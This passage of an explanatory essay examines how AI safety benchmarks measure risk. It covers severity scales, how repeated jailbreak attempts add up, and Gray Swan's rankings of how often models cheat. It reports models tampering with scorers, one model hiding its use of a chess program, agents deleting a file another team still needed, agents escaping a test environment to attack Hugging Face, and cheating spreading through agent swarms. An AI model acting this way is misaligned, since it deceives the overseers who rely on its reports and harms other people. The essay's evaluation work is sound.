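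Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and that only 14 of those justify their levels with sources such as earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on the designers' own judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Benchmarks typically report a failure rate without a confidence interval, and some call it a probability of unsafe behaviour when it is only a frequency on chosen prompts. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that considers both whether a response makes harm more likely and how severe the harm would be, a definition that most of the reviewed benchmarks don't meet.

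Even a benchmark with severity levels may not provide numbers that anyone can multiply. A scale from 1 to 4 puts failures in order without showing how much worse a 4 is than a 1. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has data that show why this matters. It collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, and all but 27 have a severity rating. The last two columns show how much of the total harm each level would account for under two possible ways of turning the levels into numbers:

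| Severity | Reports | Levels count as 1, 2, 3, 4 | Levels count as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 22% | 1% |
| Minor | 1,373 | 42% | 7% |
| Significant | 618 | 28% | 31% |
| Severe | 121 | 7% | 61% |

Severe incidents account for little of the harm on the first scale but most of it on the second. The second scale is probably closer to the truth, since the site defines "negligible" as no real damage and "severe" as irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a needless extra file. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the collection, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

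Yu and colleagues recommend calling benchmark results "observed frequencies" instead of probabilities, adjusting them for how common each kind of request is, and giving reasons for severity levels. They also want designers to list the risks a benchmark leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do, and to search for new kinds of failure. By their count, 170 benchmarks test only known risks with predetermined triggers. They also recommend tying measurements to real outcomes, because halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

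This is good advice, but much of it requires data on real conversations that only the developers have. The methods are also unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out open questions about how to quantify these risks.

### Attackers who keep trying

An average over all traffic is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Attackers can send only hard requests, and they can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

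$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model resists 98% of attacks, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If a thousand people each did this, about 640 of them would succeed, though their 50,000 requests would be a tiny part of a popular service's traffic. When one success is enough, as with instructions for a weapon, the number of attackers who succeed is a better measure of harm than the number of bad answers, which would average 1,000 because some attackers succeed more than once.

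Halving the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1% would cut an attacker's chance over 50 attempts from 64% to 39%. But an attacker who made 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance. Training a model to resist attacks therefore mostly increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. This helps much more if the provider also bans accounts that keep trying.

Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one recent test, attackers tried to get leading models to help with chemical weapons. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon.

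Real attempts often aren't independent. Suppose a model's 2% failure rate comes from always answering 2% of requests and always refusing the rest. An attacker who repeated the same request 50 times would still have only a 2% chance of success. In general, the formula overestimates the attacker's chance when some requests or attackers are consistently more likely to succeed than others, and underestimates it when attackers learn from each refusal and their chances improve.

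Gray Swan's public attack contests suggest very large differences between attackers. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. At that rate, somebody sending 50 independent messages would have a 76% chance of at least one break. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, yet only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Many people probably sent only a few messages, and an attack can take several messages to set up, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 76% and 26%. The 2.8% figure therefore overstates the success rate of a typical participant and understates that of a skilled one.

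A tester can avoid assuming independence by measuring repeated attacks directly. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, in which GPT-6 Astra had to resist every attempt, gives a worst-case score for each attacker's budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed. Scores at several budgets show how quickly protection wears away. These are invented scores for two models that look identical when an attacker has one attempt:

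| Attacker's budget | Model G: every attempt has a 2% chance | Model H: 2% of requests always work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 98% | 98% |
| 10 attempts | 82% | 98% |
| 50 attempts | 36% | 98% |
| 200 attempts | 2% | 98% |

Model H is far safer against someone who keeps asking for one particular thing. But an attacker who would accept any of many dangerous answers could look for the 2% of requests that work.

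OpenAI ran its test without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect its products, so an attacker would have a harder time with the real service. How much harder depends on whether those safeguards catch the attacks that the model already resists or the ones it misses.

### Comparing offline tests with real use

Developers can check a hard test by measuring the same behaviour in live conversations. OpenAI did this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Its offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. On this test, where lower scores are better, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, 64% below GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI then tried gpt-5-main with real users and graded a random sample of its responses. They were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

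The hard test therefore predicted the size of the improvement quite well. We can't check whether it predicted how common sycophancy is in live use, because OpenAI published how much sycophancy fell but not the rate itself. The offline score reflects the degree of sycophancy, so a score of 0.052 doesn't mean that 5.2% of responses are sycophantic, either in the test or in use.

Such a match was more likely here because the test messages resembled what people really send, and sycophancy comes up in ordinary conversations without anybody attacking the model. Gains on jailbreak tests may not carry over as well. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to produce whatever the grader scored well. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, for alignment tests in general, it is hard to tell whether training simply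 taught models to game them. Live conversations partly address this problem because they contain messages the model has never seen, but if a similar grader judged them, it would miss the same things.

The GPT-5 card's figures on factual errors match less well. OpenAI measured errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and also on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers:

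| Measure | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, realistic prompts with web browsing | 26% lower | 65% lower |
| Responses with a major error, realistic prompts with web browsing | 44% lower | 78% lower |
| Error rate on SimpleQA, without the web | 10% lower | 13% lower |

Somebody who saw only SimpleQA would have concluded that gpt-5-thinking was barely more reliable than o3. Differences in web access can't fully explain why the tests gave different results, because even without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on two other public sets of prompts that ask for long answers. The kind of question must matter a good deal. A short question about an obscure fact tests what a model remembers, while a long answer gives it many chances to leave out claims it isn't sure of.

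Neither pair of results gives a general rule for using a hard test's score to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use. The sycophancy result does show that a developer can compare the two for one behaviour at a time, with fairly little extra work once a new model is in a trial with users.

Rare and serious failures need a different approach, because a trial might not include any. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a sample should contain easy and hard tasks in roughly the same proportions as the staff's work. However, customers may use the model differently, and OpenAI cautions that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

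### Gray Swan's cheating test

Companies choosing a model for their own agents have no such records of other companies' traffic, so they may turn to a public ranking. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates vary enormously:

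| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves and keep them private to prevent their use in training data. The scenarios aren't a random sample of what people ask agents to do, although Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary. A scenario can reveal cheating only if it offers a way to cheat, and many real tasks may not offer one. If one real task in 100 did, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 80 tasks per million and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 6,280. If only one in 10,000 did, they would cheat on about 1 and 63 tasks per million, respectively.

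The ranking is good evidence that the models at the bottom cheat much more readily than those at the top when they get the chance, but weaker evidence about the order of the top models. Each scenario makes up 4% of the score, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as the two Claude models. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a different choice of scenarios could change the order of the top few models.

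The wording of a scenario can matter just as much. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which Astra was told it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" to ask the model to rely on its own reasoning, and it used the program in none of five games. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted them as part of its ability. The failure to mention the program is harder to excuse, but the drop in use shows how much a cheating rate can depend on one phrase. If the rate changed this much in one of 25 scenarios, the average would move by four percentage points.

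Measuring low rates also requires very accurate detection. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would have a measured cheating rate of 1%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Judges can also miss cheating, so AISI treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

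The average treats every scenario as equally serious, although some cheating does more harm than others. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal contrasts this kind of test with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer escaped their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A model that rarely cheated, but did so as seriously as those agents did, could do more damage than one that often took small shortcuts.

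Cheating on small tasks may still be a warning about larger ones, an argument quoted in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. Faisal reports research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But that research concerns the effects of training, and doesn't show that a ranking on small tasks predicts the ranking on dangerous ones. The ranking already changes between the tracker's own tests. Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than the top-ranked models but are among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they read.

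A low score may also not hold when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If each of 50 agents had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is 33%. Once the others could see what it had done, their own chances would rise above 0.8%, so a test of agents working alone would understate how often the team cheats.
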